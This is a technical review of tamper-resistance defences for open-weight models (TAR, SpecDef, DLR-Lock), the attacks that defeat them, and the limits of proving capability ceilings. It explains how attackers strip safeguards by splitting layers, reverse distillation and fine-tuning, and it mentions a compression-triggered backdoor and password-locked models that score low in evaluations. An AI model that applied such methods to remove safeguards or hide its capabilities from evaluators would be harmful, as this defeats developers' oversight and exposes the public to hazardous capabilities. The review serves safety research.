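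He has come to think those weaknesses matter more. In 2025 he doubted that a model with access to hazardous papers would help someone much more than the papers themselves. By late 2026 he was using AI agents to run his own experiments, which helped him a great deal even though he already knew how to code. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it in a prompt, and that nobody yet knows how to build one.

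Casper and colleagues, whose review of open-weight safety O'Brien co-wrote, similarly say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. They read the evidence as showing that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies, such as toxic language, that require no specialist knowledge. They also ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter correctly judged harmless. One commenter on O'Brien's posts similarly suggests that future models might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics. A filter could prevent this only by removing much of what makes the model useful.

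Hacking is hard to exclude from training because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. O'Brien considers that effect weak. Even before anyone fine-tuned it, the filtered model was better at hacking than its predecessor.

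## Weights altered to make fine-tuning expensive

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, but anyone with the missing material can try to add it by fine-tuning. A developer could instead alter the weights to make fine-tuning itself slow or expensive, whatever data the attacker has. If reaching a dangerous level of capability then cost more than an attacker could spend, a capability ceiling for that attacker's budget would hold even after the weights were public.

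### Earlier defences and the learning rate

Early attempts trained models to resist fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning updates.

Later tests were less favourable. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned models protected by TAR and nine other methods on the WMDP-Bio exam, and counted the updates each model needed to score above 60%. The table gives the average number of updates for TAR and for an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B at four learning rates (step sizes).

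| Learning rate | Unprotected | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Not reached in 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 |

TAR slowed the attack but did not stop it. At the lowest rate, the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510 updates, so a tester who tried only that rate would have thought the defence much stronger than it was. At the highest rate, the attack overcame all ten methods within 130 updates on average, and all except data filtering within 70.

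### SpecDef: forcing the attacker to take small steps

The same paper, from February 2026, introduces a defence called SpecDef (spectral deformation), which is meant to slow learning down. It resembles the rescaling that Rosati and colleagues later used to make a filtered model learn faster.

Gradient descent becomes unstable when its steps are too large for the curvature of the error, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its error is

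½(1,000,000u² + v²).

An update with step size η multiplies u by 1 − 1,000,000η and v by 1 − η. If η is above 0.000002, u grows with every update and training fails. At η = 0.000001, u reaches zero in one update, but v needs about 690,000 updates to halve. Without the factor of a million, a step size of 1 would bring both u and v to zero in one update. Real training also rounds numbers, so very small changes can disappear. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below 0.000001.

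SpecDef creates steep directions like u on purpose. A matrix of weights stretches some directions of its input more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values by a number α and inserts a new layer that shrinks the same directions by α. If the original layer stretches a direction by 3 and α is 1,000, the altered layer stretches it by 3,000 and the inserted layer divides the result by 1,000, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Altering ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

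### What the slowdown proof covers

Rosati and colleagues prove that SpecDef can raise the largest curvature above any level the developer chooses without changing the outputs. Their lower bound on the curvature is the product of a weight matrix's largest singular value and factors that depend on how the neighbouring parts of the calculation line up. If those parts line up badly, the factors can be close to zero, and the developer may have to alter more layers.

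The paper then uses standard results about how curvature affects training speed. For a convex (bowl-shaped) error and the best method that uses only gradients, the guarantee is that an attacker gets within e of the lowest error after

k ≥ √(2Ld²/e) − 1

updates, where L is the largest curvature and d is the distance to the best weights. Multiplying L by a million makes this number about a thousand times larger.

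This is weaker than a certificate, because the formula gives a number of updates that is always enough, and some attacks need fewer. A moderate α can help the attacker. In one experiment on harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B passed the target after 293 updates on average without SpecDef, but with α = 1,000 the three runs ended after 33. Most of these were apparently successful, though at least one damaged the model's general language ability. Inflated weights produce larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as the steps stay small enough to be stable.

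SpecDef is meant for much larger values of α. Rosati and colleagues tried to reteach biology to a Llama model that had been trained to forget it. With α = 10,000, every attempt failed after about ten updates, at all five learning rates tried. They counted a run as failed once the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Before fine-tuning, the altered models scored within about a point of the original on general benchmarks, even at α = 1 billion. Three training methods designed to cope with curvature also failed once α was large enough.

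SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, so a developer who used it would be giving up one of the main reasons to publish weights.

### How an informed attacker restores the speed

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply each inserted layer back into its neighbour, which removes the inflated values with almost no computation. They also prove a more general limit, since a developer might try to disguise the inserted layers.

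The attack splits one large stretch into several moderate ones. For example, a layer that stretches a direction by 1,000,000 can become three layers that each stretch it by 100. In general, if the largest singular value in a model with n layers is M, the attacker can reduce it to the kth root of M by inserting at most (k − 1)n layers. The model's size grows linearly with k, and k only needs to grow with the number of zeros in M. If the layer stretched the direction by a trillion instead of a million, the attacker would need six layers instead of three.

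The attack worked as predicted on a Llama model with one altered layer. The table shows how many updates the attack needed to reach 60% on the biology exam. Without SpecDef, the same attack needed 80 updates.

| Layers the attacker added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1 | 130 | Failed | Failed |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | Failed |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

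Undoing SpecDef this way takes more memory and time when every layer is altered. On a small model, SmolLM2-360M, the attacker needed about four times as many weights at α = 100,000 and ten times as many at α = 10 million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per update rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A funded team could easily handle these increases, though they would inconvenience a hobbyist.

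Rosati and colleagues prove that in standard networks, with bounded inputs and no other component that amplifies signals too much, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Any defence that slows training by raising curvature, not just SpecDef, is therefore open to the same attack. They conclude that such defences can make it harder to remove a safeguard by accident, but offer little protection against a capable attacker.

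### Adaptation cost and the locking factor

The number of updates is a poor measure of what an attack costs, since each update may need a bigger model or more memory. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a study from Apple, define the cost directly. The adaptation cost of reaching performance p from weights w is

C(w → p) = the least cost of any feasible strategy that reaches p from w.

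They measure it in hours of graphics-processor time. Failed trials count too, if the attacker needs them to find good settings. A defence has a locking factor κ if, for every task and every level p,

C(locked weights → p) ≥ κ × C(original weights → p).

Suppose an attacker could bring a locked model to 80% by fine-tuning it directly for $50,000, or by undoing the lock and then fine-tuning it for a total of $12,000. The adaptation cost is the lower figure, $12,000. If the original model could reach 80% for $5,000, the lock has made direct fine-tuning ten times as expensive, but the locking factor is at most 2.4.

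Under this definition, the ceiling claim that nobody with budget B can reach 80% is true when the adaptation cost of reaching 80% is greater than B. A developer who times one attack learns only that the adaptation cost is no higher than that attack's cost.

An attack can also require very little compute even after a large proportional increase. The twentyfold increase that Glarou and Jaggi achieved lengthened the attack from about six seconds to two minutes on a processor sustaining 100 trillion operations a second, using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

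### DLR-Lock: cheap to run, expensive to train

Apple's own defence, DLR-Lock, published in May 2026, relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. During training, it normally has to keep them, because it works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change.

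DLR-Lock replaces the feed-forward block in every layer with a chain of about 140 very thin layers that together have roughly as many weights as the block. In Qwen3-0.6B, each thin layer takes a list of 1,024 numbers, compresses it to 32, applies a simple function, expands the result back to 1,024 and adds it to the original list. The thin layers have few weights, but training has to store a list of 1,024 numbers for each of them for every token.

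The developer first trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together so that the whole model predicts the same next words as the original.

Sakamoto and colleagues changed the architecture because searching for weights that resist training had not worked. On a small digit-recognition network, they had to use gradient descent to look for weights where gradient descent works badly, ones that gave the same outputs but had much higher curvature. None of their runs found any, although simple rescaling shows that such weights exist.

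The lock makes the model slower and less capable for ordinary users. With the fastest software in the study, the locked Qwen3-8B took 22% longer to read a 32,768-token prompt, and more than twice as long for many short ones. Its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to too little imitation training and to using different text from Qwen's original training data, and they expect a developer locking its own model to do better. No one has yet shown this at a useful scale, so part of the protection may come from the published model being worse.

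### The proved factor and its assumptions

Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the locking factor against the simplest attack grows at least in proportion to d/r, where d is the length of the list passing through the chain (1,024 in the example) and r is its compressed length (32). This ratio is 32 for all three sizes of Qwen3 they locked, but the proof does not determine the constant of proportionality, so it does not establish a locking factor of 32.

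It also makes several assumptions:

- The attacker keeps every intermediate result in memory.
- The locked and original models need the same amount of training text to reach the target.
- Training speed is proportional to the number of examples that fit in memory at once.
- The feed-forward blocks account for most of the memory used for intermediate results.

Attackers can easily avoid the first condition by using gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that discards most intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. Recalculating everything once adds about a third to the computation. The factor in the proof therefore applies to only one way of fine-tuning, whereas adaptation cost is defined as the minimum over all ways.

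### Measured costs and adaptive attacks

The experiments use checkpointing. Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned locked and unlocked models on Wikipedia text at several learning rates, then compared what each model needed to reach the locked model's best loss. The table gives the locked model's requirement as a multiple of the unlocked model's. "Apple" marks models the team trained from scratch.

| Model | Training text | Computation | Running time |
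|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 109 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0 | 13.3 | 189 |
| Apple, 0.6B | 2.5 | 3.3 | 62 |
| Apple, 1.7B | 3.1 | 4.2 | 48 |
| Apple, 8B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 40 |

The running times come from unoptimised software, so they overstate the time a skilled attacker would need. Better software could bring the ratio down towards the computation figure, though probably not all the way, because training moves far more data in and out of memory than running the model does. The real factor for this attack probably lies between the last two columns.

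The extra training text has little to do with the depth of the chains. When Sakamoto and colleagues varied the depth in Apple's 1.7-billion-weight model from 142 links to 2, and also tried a single wide layer, fine-tuning levelled off at about the same loss each time. They conclude that this part of the resistance comes from the mismatch between the new blocks and the rest of the model. Depth mainly affects memory use and the time each update takes.

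Some tasks were much easier to teach than others. When the models learned to label film reviews as positive or negative, the locked 8-billion-weight model reached 90% accuracy in 164 updates and the unlocked one in 174. Only its slower updates protected the locked model, and they made the attack take about 15 times as long. On a collection of harmful answers, the locked version of the same model needed about 1.9 times as much training text to reach its best loss as the unlocked version needed to reach that same loss. The team measured only how well the models predicted those answers, not whether they produced harmful ones.

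Sakamoto and colleagues also tried attacks tailored to the lock. Freezing the chains and training only the rest of the model still requires the extra memory, because backpropagation has to pass through every link. They tested this by training small LoRA adapters on the attention layers. The best loss was 2.64, compared with 2.50 for fine-tuning the whole locked model and 2.34 for the unlocked one. Keeping the learning rate constant did not close the gap either.

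The most serious attack is reverse distillation, in which the attacker trains ordinary blocks to imitate the chains and so recovers a model that takes little compute to fine-tune. On Qwen3-0.6B, this took about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ used to lock the model and about 50 times as many as one ordinary fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving when the experiment stopped, so a full recovery would take more operations. Attackers who used general web text instead of the developer's locking data made slower progress.

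Unlocking the model takes as much compute as fifty fine-tuning runs, which is a lot for someone who wants only one altered model. But an attacker has to do it only once and can then publish the recovered model. If a hundred people fine-tuned that model, the unlocking would amount to half an ordinary run per person. Sakamoto and colleagues did not test replacing only some of the chains. They expect this to fall between direct fine-tuning and full recovery in both compute and effect.

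### What the two proofs leave open

The SpecDef theorem limits how much a whole class of defences can achieve, because it describes an attack that works against all of them and needs only modest resources. The DLR-Lock theorem shows that one simple attack needs more resources against the altered weights. To support a capability ceiling, a developer would need a lower bound on the resources required by any successful attack, and neither theorem gives one.

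DLR-Lock partly escapes the SpecDef limit. Splitting large stretches into smaller ones restores learning speed when high curvature is the problem, but it does not reduce the number of intermediate results that training has to keep. Rosati and colleagues themselves suggest looking for defences that do not depend on slowing convergence. However, the evidence that DLR-Lock resists other attacks comes from experiments by the team that designed it, and TAR also looked strong until other researchers varied the learning rate.

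### Attackers who can afford to start again

Both papers exclude attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch or distil one from the locked model. To distil it, the attacker trains an ordinary model to imitate the locked model's outputs, then fine-tunes the copy. The attacker never has to train the locked model, so making it hard to train offers no protection. Sakamoto and colleagues say that distillation costs the same order of magnitude as pretraining, and that no defence can withstand an attacker with that budget.

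A lock therefore cannot raise the adaptation cost above the cost of replacing the model and fine-tuning the replacement. Repeating the original training run of gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4 million in computing at the price assumed earlier. Even a perfect lock on its weights could not support a capability ceiling for an attacker with that much money and the skill and data to use it.

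## What a proof of an upper bound would have to state

Neither SpecDef nor DLR-Lock comes with a proved ceiling, and anyone who wanted to prove one would first have to write it out exactly.

### The claim in full

Let w be a model's released weights and B a budget. R(w, B) is the set of all the weights that permitted modifications can produce from w within that budget. C is a list of permitted scaffolds, N is the longest permitted prompt in tokens, and D is a source of tasks. The claim is that, for every w′ in R(w, B), every scaffold c in C and every prompt x of at most N tokens,

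E[s(w′, c, x, t)] < p.

Here s is the score, between 0 and 1, on one task t, and E is the average over tasks drawn at random from D. The prompt x is the same for every task, and the scaffold adds the task itself.

Without a budget for modifying the weights, the claim is false of almost any large model, because anyone could train the model for as long as they like or overwrite its weights with those of a better model of the same shape. A budget of zero allows only w′ = w, so the claim is then little help in judging the risk of publishing the weights.

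The proof would have to list the scaffolds it covers, because otherwise a scaffold could pass every task to a stronger model. It would also have to limit tokens and attempts. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, separates what a system can do within a stated budget from what it could ever do, and proves that an upgrade can move the two in opposite directions. For example, a new tool might let a system solve more problems eventually but fewer within a fixed number of tokens. A ceiling that holds at one token limit may therefore fail at a higher one.

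Without a limit on length, a prompt could contain a textbook. The limit makes the number of prompts finite, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can check them one at a time. The bound must also require x to be chosen before the task is seen, because someone who had seen the task could write the answer into x.

The tasks have to be new draws from D for a similar reason. If D were a fixed list of 100 questions, a prompt or a fine-tuned model could contain all the answers. A low average can also hide one dangerous success. A model that always gives one working recipe for a nerve agent but fails at 999 other tasks scores 0.1%, so a developer worried about that recipe needs a much narrower D.

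A computer must be able to calculate the score s from the model's output. A multiple-choice exam meets this condition, but "talks a novice through making a nerve agent" does not, so a proof would cover a stand-in for the real danger.

Usually D is also available only as a sample. Suppose a developer proves a worst-case score for each of 1,000 sampled tasks. To claim a ceiling of 50% on new tasks with 95% confidence, a standard inequality requires a margin of

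√(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039,

so the average of those worst cases must be below 46.1%. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, build this correction into their certificates and warn that a certificate without it can be unsound. Sampling works here because the claim concerns a single average. Liu proves that if tasks come from a continuous range, no finite number of tests can pin down a system's whole pattern of behaviour, and the worst-case error stays as large as it was before any testing.

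A proof could first find a set that contains every weight vector in R(w, B), and then show that every member of that set stays below p. Reachability bounds help with the first step and distance bounds with the second. The first step would be unnecessary if the limit held for every possible weight vector.

### Bounds for all weights within a distance

Small changes to the weights can switch on behaviour that is almost absent from the original model. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, trained an image classifier with a backdoor meant to stay inactive until someone compressed the final layer. Before compression, the classifier gave images with a white square in the corner the attacker's chosen label 10% of the time, about chance for ten labels. After slight compression, this rose to 96%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than a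 percentage point.

A distance bound guarantees that an answer stays the same for all weights within some distance of the originals. To get a ceiling from it, a tester would count the wrong answers that provably stay wrong. If 600 of 1,000 tasks have such answers, no weights within that distance can score above 40% on the full set.

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives such a bound for a change in one layer. The bound is the largest shift the change could cause in that layer's output, multiplied by the most that each later layer could amplify the shift.

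The multiplication causes trouble in deep networks. Take a chain of ten layers with one weight each, where every layer after the first doubles its input. Feed it an input of 1 and change the first weight by 0.01. The first layer's output moves by 0.01, and nine doublings turn that into

0.01 × 2⁹ = 5.12.

If the model's top answer leads the runner-up by 1, a bound of 5.12 cannot rule out a different answer. The guarantee would cover only changes below 1/512, or about 0.002. The output in this chain does move by 5.12, so no valid proof could give a smaller bound.

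In wider networks, the bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a change, so the bound allows a change to grow fourfold, but every change leaves the second layer at its original size.

Evans and Tanner avoid some of this slack with an exact formula for a single layer. For one input, the smallest change to the layer's weights that produces a chosen new output is

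(distance the layer's output must move) ÷ (length of the layer's input).

If the output has to move by 2 and the input has length 5, the smallest weight change that achieves this has size 0.4. The formula assumes that the rest of the network can be run backwards near that point. In a five-layer test network, the smallest change to the fourth layer that would flip an answer had size 0.104, and training produced one of size 0.110.

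An attacker need not stick to one layer, however. In a ten-layer network, the total change needed to alter an answer fell as Evans and Tanner let more layers move together. For changes anywhere in the network they use a more general bound. If the margin is γ, and the outputs change by at most L for each unit of distance the weights move, then an answer cannot change until the weights have moved at least

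γ / (√2 × L).

They applied this to one image and ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, with a margin of 2.55 and an estimated L of about 564. The resulting radius is 0.0032, or about one millionth per weight when spread over the network's roughly 11 million weights. Random noise of 0.005 per weight, the size Gan and Isola used to measure density, would move the network about 5,000 times as far as that radius.

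Even this radius is not fully proved, because Evans and Tanner estimated L from the slope at the original weights, and a proof needs a bound on the slope throughout the neighborhood. They also applied their methods to Phi-2, a small language model, but they describe the linearised version of their exact formula as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replace the single distance with a separate range for each weight. They pass these ranges through the network, computing the lowest and highest value that each intermediate number could take. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. The resulting bounds can be loose because the method does not track how numbers are related. If a number lies between 0 and 1, the method puts that number minus itself between −1 and 1, although the answer is always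 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so in a deep network the safe ranges for the early layers may shrink almost to nothing.

Their guarantee has nearly the same form as the full claim. It covers every possible dataset and training method, and keeps the expected error on an earlier task below a chosen level. The same definition would describe a ceiling if it bounded the score instead of the error. The guarantee holds because, after each update, the trainer moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and an update would set a weight to 0.75, the trainer sets it to 0.6. An attacker with a copy of the weights would skip this step and leave the weight at 0.75, where the guarantee does not apply.

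### Bounds on where training can lead

Reachability bounds follow the training process itself and enclose every set of weights that it could produce. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, consider what happens if someone changes, removes or replaces up to n training examples. Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Start from the known initial weights.
2. For each training example, find the lowest and highest gradient that each weight could have.
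3. Widen these limits to allow for the worst n altered examples.
4. Apply the update at both extremes, which gives a range for each weight.
5. Repeat, allowing for every combination of weights in the current ranges.

Suppose a weight is 1, its gradient could be anything from −2 to 3, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one update the weight lies between 0.7 and 1.2. The bounds on the next gradient have to cover every weight in that range, so the range usually keeps growing.

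Exact versions exist, but they are slow. On a toy problem with ten weights and 128 examples, Sosnin and colleagues asked where the weights could end up if someone flipped a single label. The simple method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340, while an exact method took 54 minutes and narrowed the total to 15. Trying every flip confirmed that each end of every exact range could be reached by flipping one label.

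An attacker who fine-tunes a model can choose all the data, not just n examples. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) covers this case by setting n to the size of the training set, so that the enclosure contains the result of training on every possible dataset of that size. The paper uses it to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, but a proof of a ceiling could start from the same enclosure. The main practical difficulty is that the ranges may become too wide to be useful as networks get deeper or training gets longer.

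These bounds hold for any data, but only if the initial weights, the learning rate, the number of updates and the order of the examples stay fixed. For instance, if each update moves the weights by at most 0.001, a hundred updates can move them by at most 0.1, whatever the data. But an attacker can run a thousand updates or raise the learning rate. Even at 0.001 per update, four updates could move ResNet18's weights beyond its radius of 0.0032.

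### Limits that hold for every set of weights

Some ceilings hold without any limit on budget. If two patients have identical charts but different diseases, a model that sees only the charts cannot tell them apart, so its average accuracy on the pair is at most 50%, whatever its weights and however long it reasons. Liu proves a general version of this limit and extends it to tasks that change slightly over time. The limit disappears if a scaffold supplies a blood test that distinguishes the patients. Such proofs are sound, but they depend on missing information, which an attacker may be able to provide.

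Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), presents a theorem that a transformer's accuracy has a ceiling past a certain depth of reasoning. According to the theorem, this threshold depends on the model's number of layers and width, and training cannot move it. Guo measured the threshold at between 19 and 31 for twelve architectures. Fine-tuning on worked solutions of the best length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. That result fits the theorem, but an experiment with one kind of fine-tuning cannot establish what all training would do, so the claim that the ceiling exists depends on the proof and its assumptions.

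According to Guo, systems with tools do better than reasoning models on long software tasks. A theorem about the bare model would therefore have to exclude such tools from C.

A model can also get past a limit on what it can do in one pass if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps. Suppose a 20-layer model can follow at most one link per layer in a list such as "A leads to F, F leads to C". Whatever its weights, it cannot follow 50 links in a single pass. If it can write down where it has got to, it can follow 20 links, make a note, follow another 20, make another note and finish the last 10, though each pass is still limited to 20.

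An attacker can also add layers, as in the attack on SpecDef, so a limit that depends on depth has to exclude added layers or account for them. A ceiling for a whole architecture can't be lower than the best score already achieved with that architecture. If one company's model can write working exploits, no one can prove that a rival's model with the same architecture could never be trained to do so.

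Proving impossibility is hard even for well-defined arithmetic. In a May 2026 thesis, Guo still described it as a conjecture that standard transformers cannot simulate modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of remainders), and gave a partial result for a restricted class of circuits with a fixed number of layers.

### How large a network these proofs can handle

The table lists the largest or most informative cases. Some rows list large networks, but often only a small part of the network could change.

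| Work | Network | Weights that could change | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Tanner | ResNet18 | All | One image's label, using an estimated slope |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | All, within their ranges | Lowest accuracy on earlier digits |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Linear classifiers on language-model embeddings | The classifier only | Lowest accuracy on an earlier text-sorting task |
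| Sosnin and colleagues | Steering network for a car | Final dense layers only | Largest steering error after tampering with training labels |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker | Classifiers on Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B | The classifier only | Expected gap between results on training data and new data |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. A linear layer that sorts embeddings of 3,000 numbers into two groups has about 6,000 weights, and a seven-billion-weight model has more than a million times as many. No certificate in the table covers fine-tuning the language model itself.

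Even with fixed weights, an exact method must decide whether a network's output can ever exceed a threshold. For networks built from the common ReLU function, max(0, z), this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast general method is known.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows how a logic puzzle can hide inside such a network. The puzzle is a list of m clauses, such as "X is true or Y is false or Z is true", and the solver has to satisfy as many as possible. Soltanalian turns each clause into four simple units. The network's highest possible output is then

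(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any solution leaves unsatisfied. With 300 clauses, the highest output is 100 if some solution satisfies them all, and at most 90 if every solution fails at least 30. Anyone who could quickly prove that the output stays below 95 could quickly tell these two kinds of puzzle apart, which is itself NP-hard. The highest output always occurs when every input is 0 or 1, so the difficulty does not come from continuous inputs, which prompts do not have.

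Soltanalian proves that such networks survive random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight, so they are not isolated cases. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact method can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

These results concern the worst possible networks, and typical trained networks may be easier. The results also don't apply to the interval methods, which are sound but incomplete. These methods never confirm a false bound but may fail to confirm a true one. Still, the full claim contains a problem of this kind even with a budget of zero, and with a positive budget the proof must also cover every permitted change to the weights.

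### What a zero-knowledge proof can show about hidden weights

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about a model is true without revealing anything else, including the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights without disclosing them. It can then prove a statement such as "the committed weights, run on these 1,000 questions with this prompt, gave 412 correct answers". The examiner should choose the questions after the commitment, so that the developer cannot train a model to fail them.

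Guo reports that for each non-linear operation, such as ReLU, proving a network's calculation takes 110 to 190 times as much computation as doing it.

The proof guarantees that the developer did not invent the score or swap in another model for the test, but it does not rule out poor elicitation. If the model were password-locked and the examiner did not know the password, the proof of its low score would still be valid. Of the full claim, the proof establishes s only for one set of weights, one scaffold, one prompt and the sampled tasks.

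To prove a ceiling this way, the developer would need a certificate showing that the ceiling holds for all the permitted modifications, scaffolds and prompts. It could then prove in zero knowledge that a checking program accepts the certificate for the committed weights. This would keep the weights hidden, but the mathematics needed to produce the certificate is still missing.

Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a much smaller claim in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*. One party holds a network and the other holds an input. Together they compute a bound showing whether small changes to the input could alter the network's output, and the input's owner learns only the result. The computation took between 0.1 and 200 seconds on fully connected ReLU networks.

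Their method is secure two-party computation rather than a zero-knowledge proof, and it assumes that both parties follow the rules, even if they are curious about each other's data. Two rival states could not assume this. A cheating owner could feed in the weights of a weaker model, so the owner would have to commit to specific weights and prove that the calculation used them.

### When the owner can retrain the model

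Suppose two rival companies agree to keep their models below 50% on some test of hacking. One of them proves that nobody could raise the score of its committed weights above 50% with $5,000 of computing. The proof would reassure the other company about a thief with $5,000 to spend, but not about the owner, which has far more.

If the owner has 1,000 graphics processors worth $2 an hour each, it can use $5,000 of computing in two and a half hours. In about three months, it could match the computing that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, and might have a comparable new model. The original proof would still be true, but it would no longer describe what the owner can do.

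The budget in such an agreement therefore has to cover all the computing, data and staff the owner could use before the next inspection, along with any other models it holds or can download. If a public model scores 60%, a claim that the owner cannot exceed 50% is already false. The owner could still keep a narrower promise not to deploy anything that scores above 50%.

No calculation on the committed weights can reveal how many processors the owner has or whether it keeps a second model elsewhere. The other side needs separate evidence of both, and the ceiling is only as reliable as that evidence. More frequent inspections help because they reduce the computing available between proofs, but an owner with a second model ready would not need to train.

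### Distance or cost?

Defining "nearby weights" by distance has advantages. Anyone with two models of the same architecture can calculate the distance between them, it does not depend on the price of computing, and the existing certificates use it. But distance is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Overwriting a model with a stronger model's weights may move it a very long way, yet takes only a download. A useful change may be close by and still hard to find, like the skill that 5,000 random draws would almost certainly miss. Rescaling the weights can also change how far away a capability is without changing any of the model's outputs.

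Cost fits the purpose better, since attackers run out of money, data and time rather than distance. It also behaves sensibly when someone rescales a model. If the cheapest way from w to w″ might pass through w′, then

cost(w → w″) ≤ cost(w → w′) + cost(w′ → w″).

If converting between two versions of a model takes little compute in either direction, both versions must therefore need nearly the same amount of compute to reach any capability. Unlike ordinary distance, the compute needed depends on the direction of conversion. Setting every weight to zero takes a moment, but recovering the old weights without a copy could take another full training run.

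But nobody knows how to prove a useful lower bound on the resources needed for every possible attack, including those no one has invented yet. Encryption also relies on the unproved assumption that certain problems take too long to solve, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to break such assumptions. Researchers have tested resistance to fine-tuning far less.

A more modest certificate would cover only a stated family of attacks, which is how Rosati and colleagues define theirs. The family may include different optimisers, step sizes and ways of preparing the weights. The guarantee must hold for the fastest attack in the family. If it concerns computing cost rather than the number of updates, it must also include the cost of preparing the weights. A developer could then publish a claim such as "no attack on this list reaches 50% for less than $10,000", and readers could see which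 attacks the list leaves out.

The neighborhood in a capability ceiling should therefore be all the weights reachable within a budget, and distance should be a tool for proving things about them. Distance is most useful when someone controls the updates. A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights on its own servers can fix the training procedure or move every weight back into its permitted range. The weights then cannot leave the certified set, however much a customer spends on the service. If the company could also prove that everything in the set stays below p for every permitted prompt and scaffold, the ceiling would hold for those customers, but not for a thief who copied the weights.
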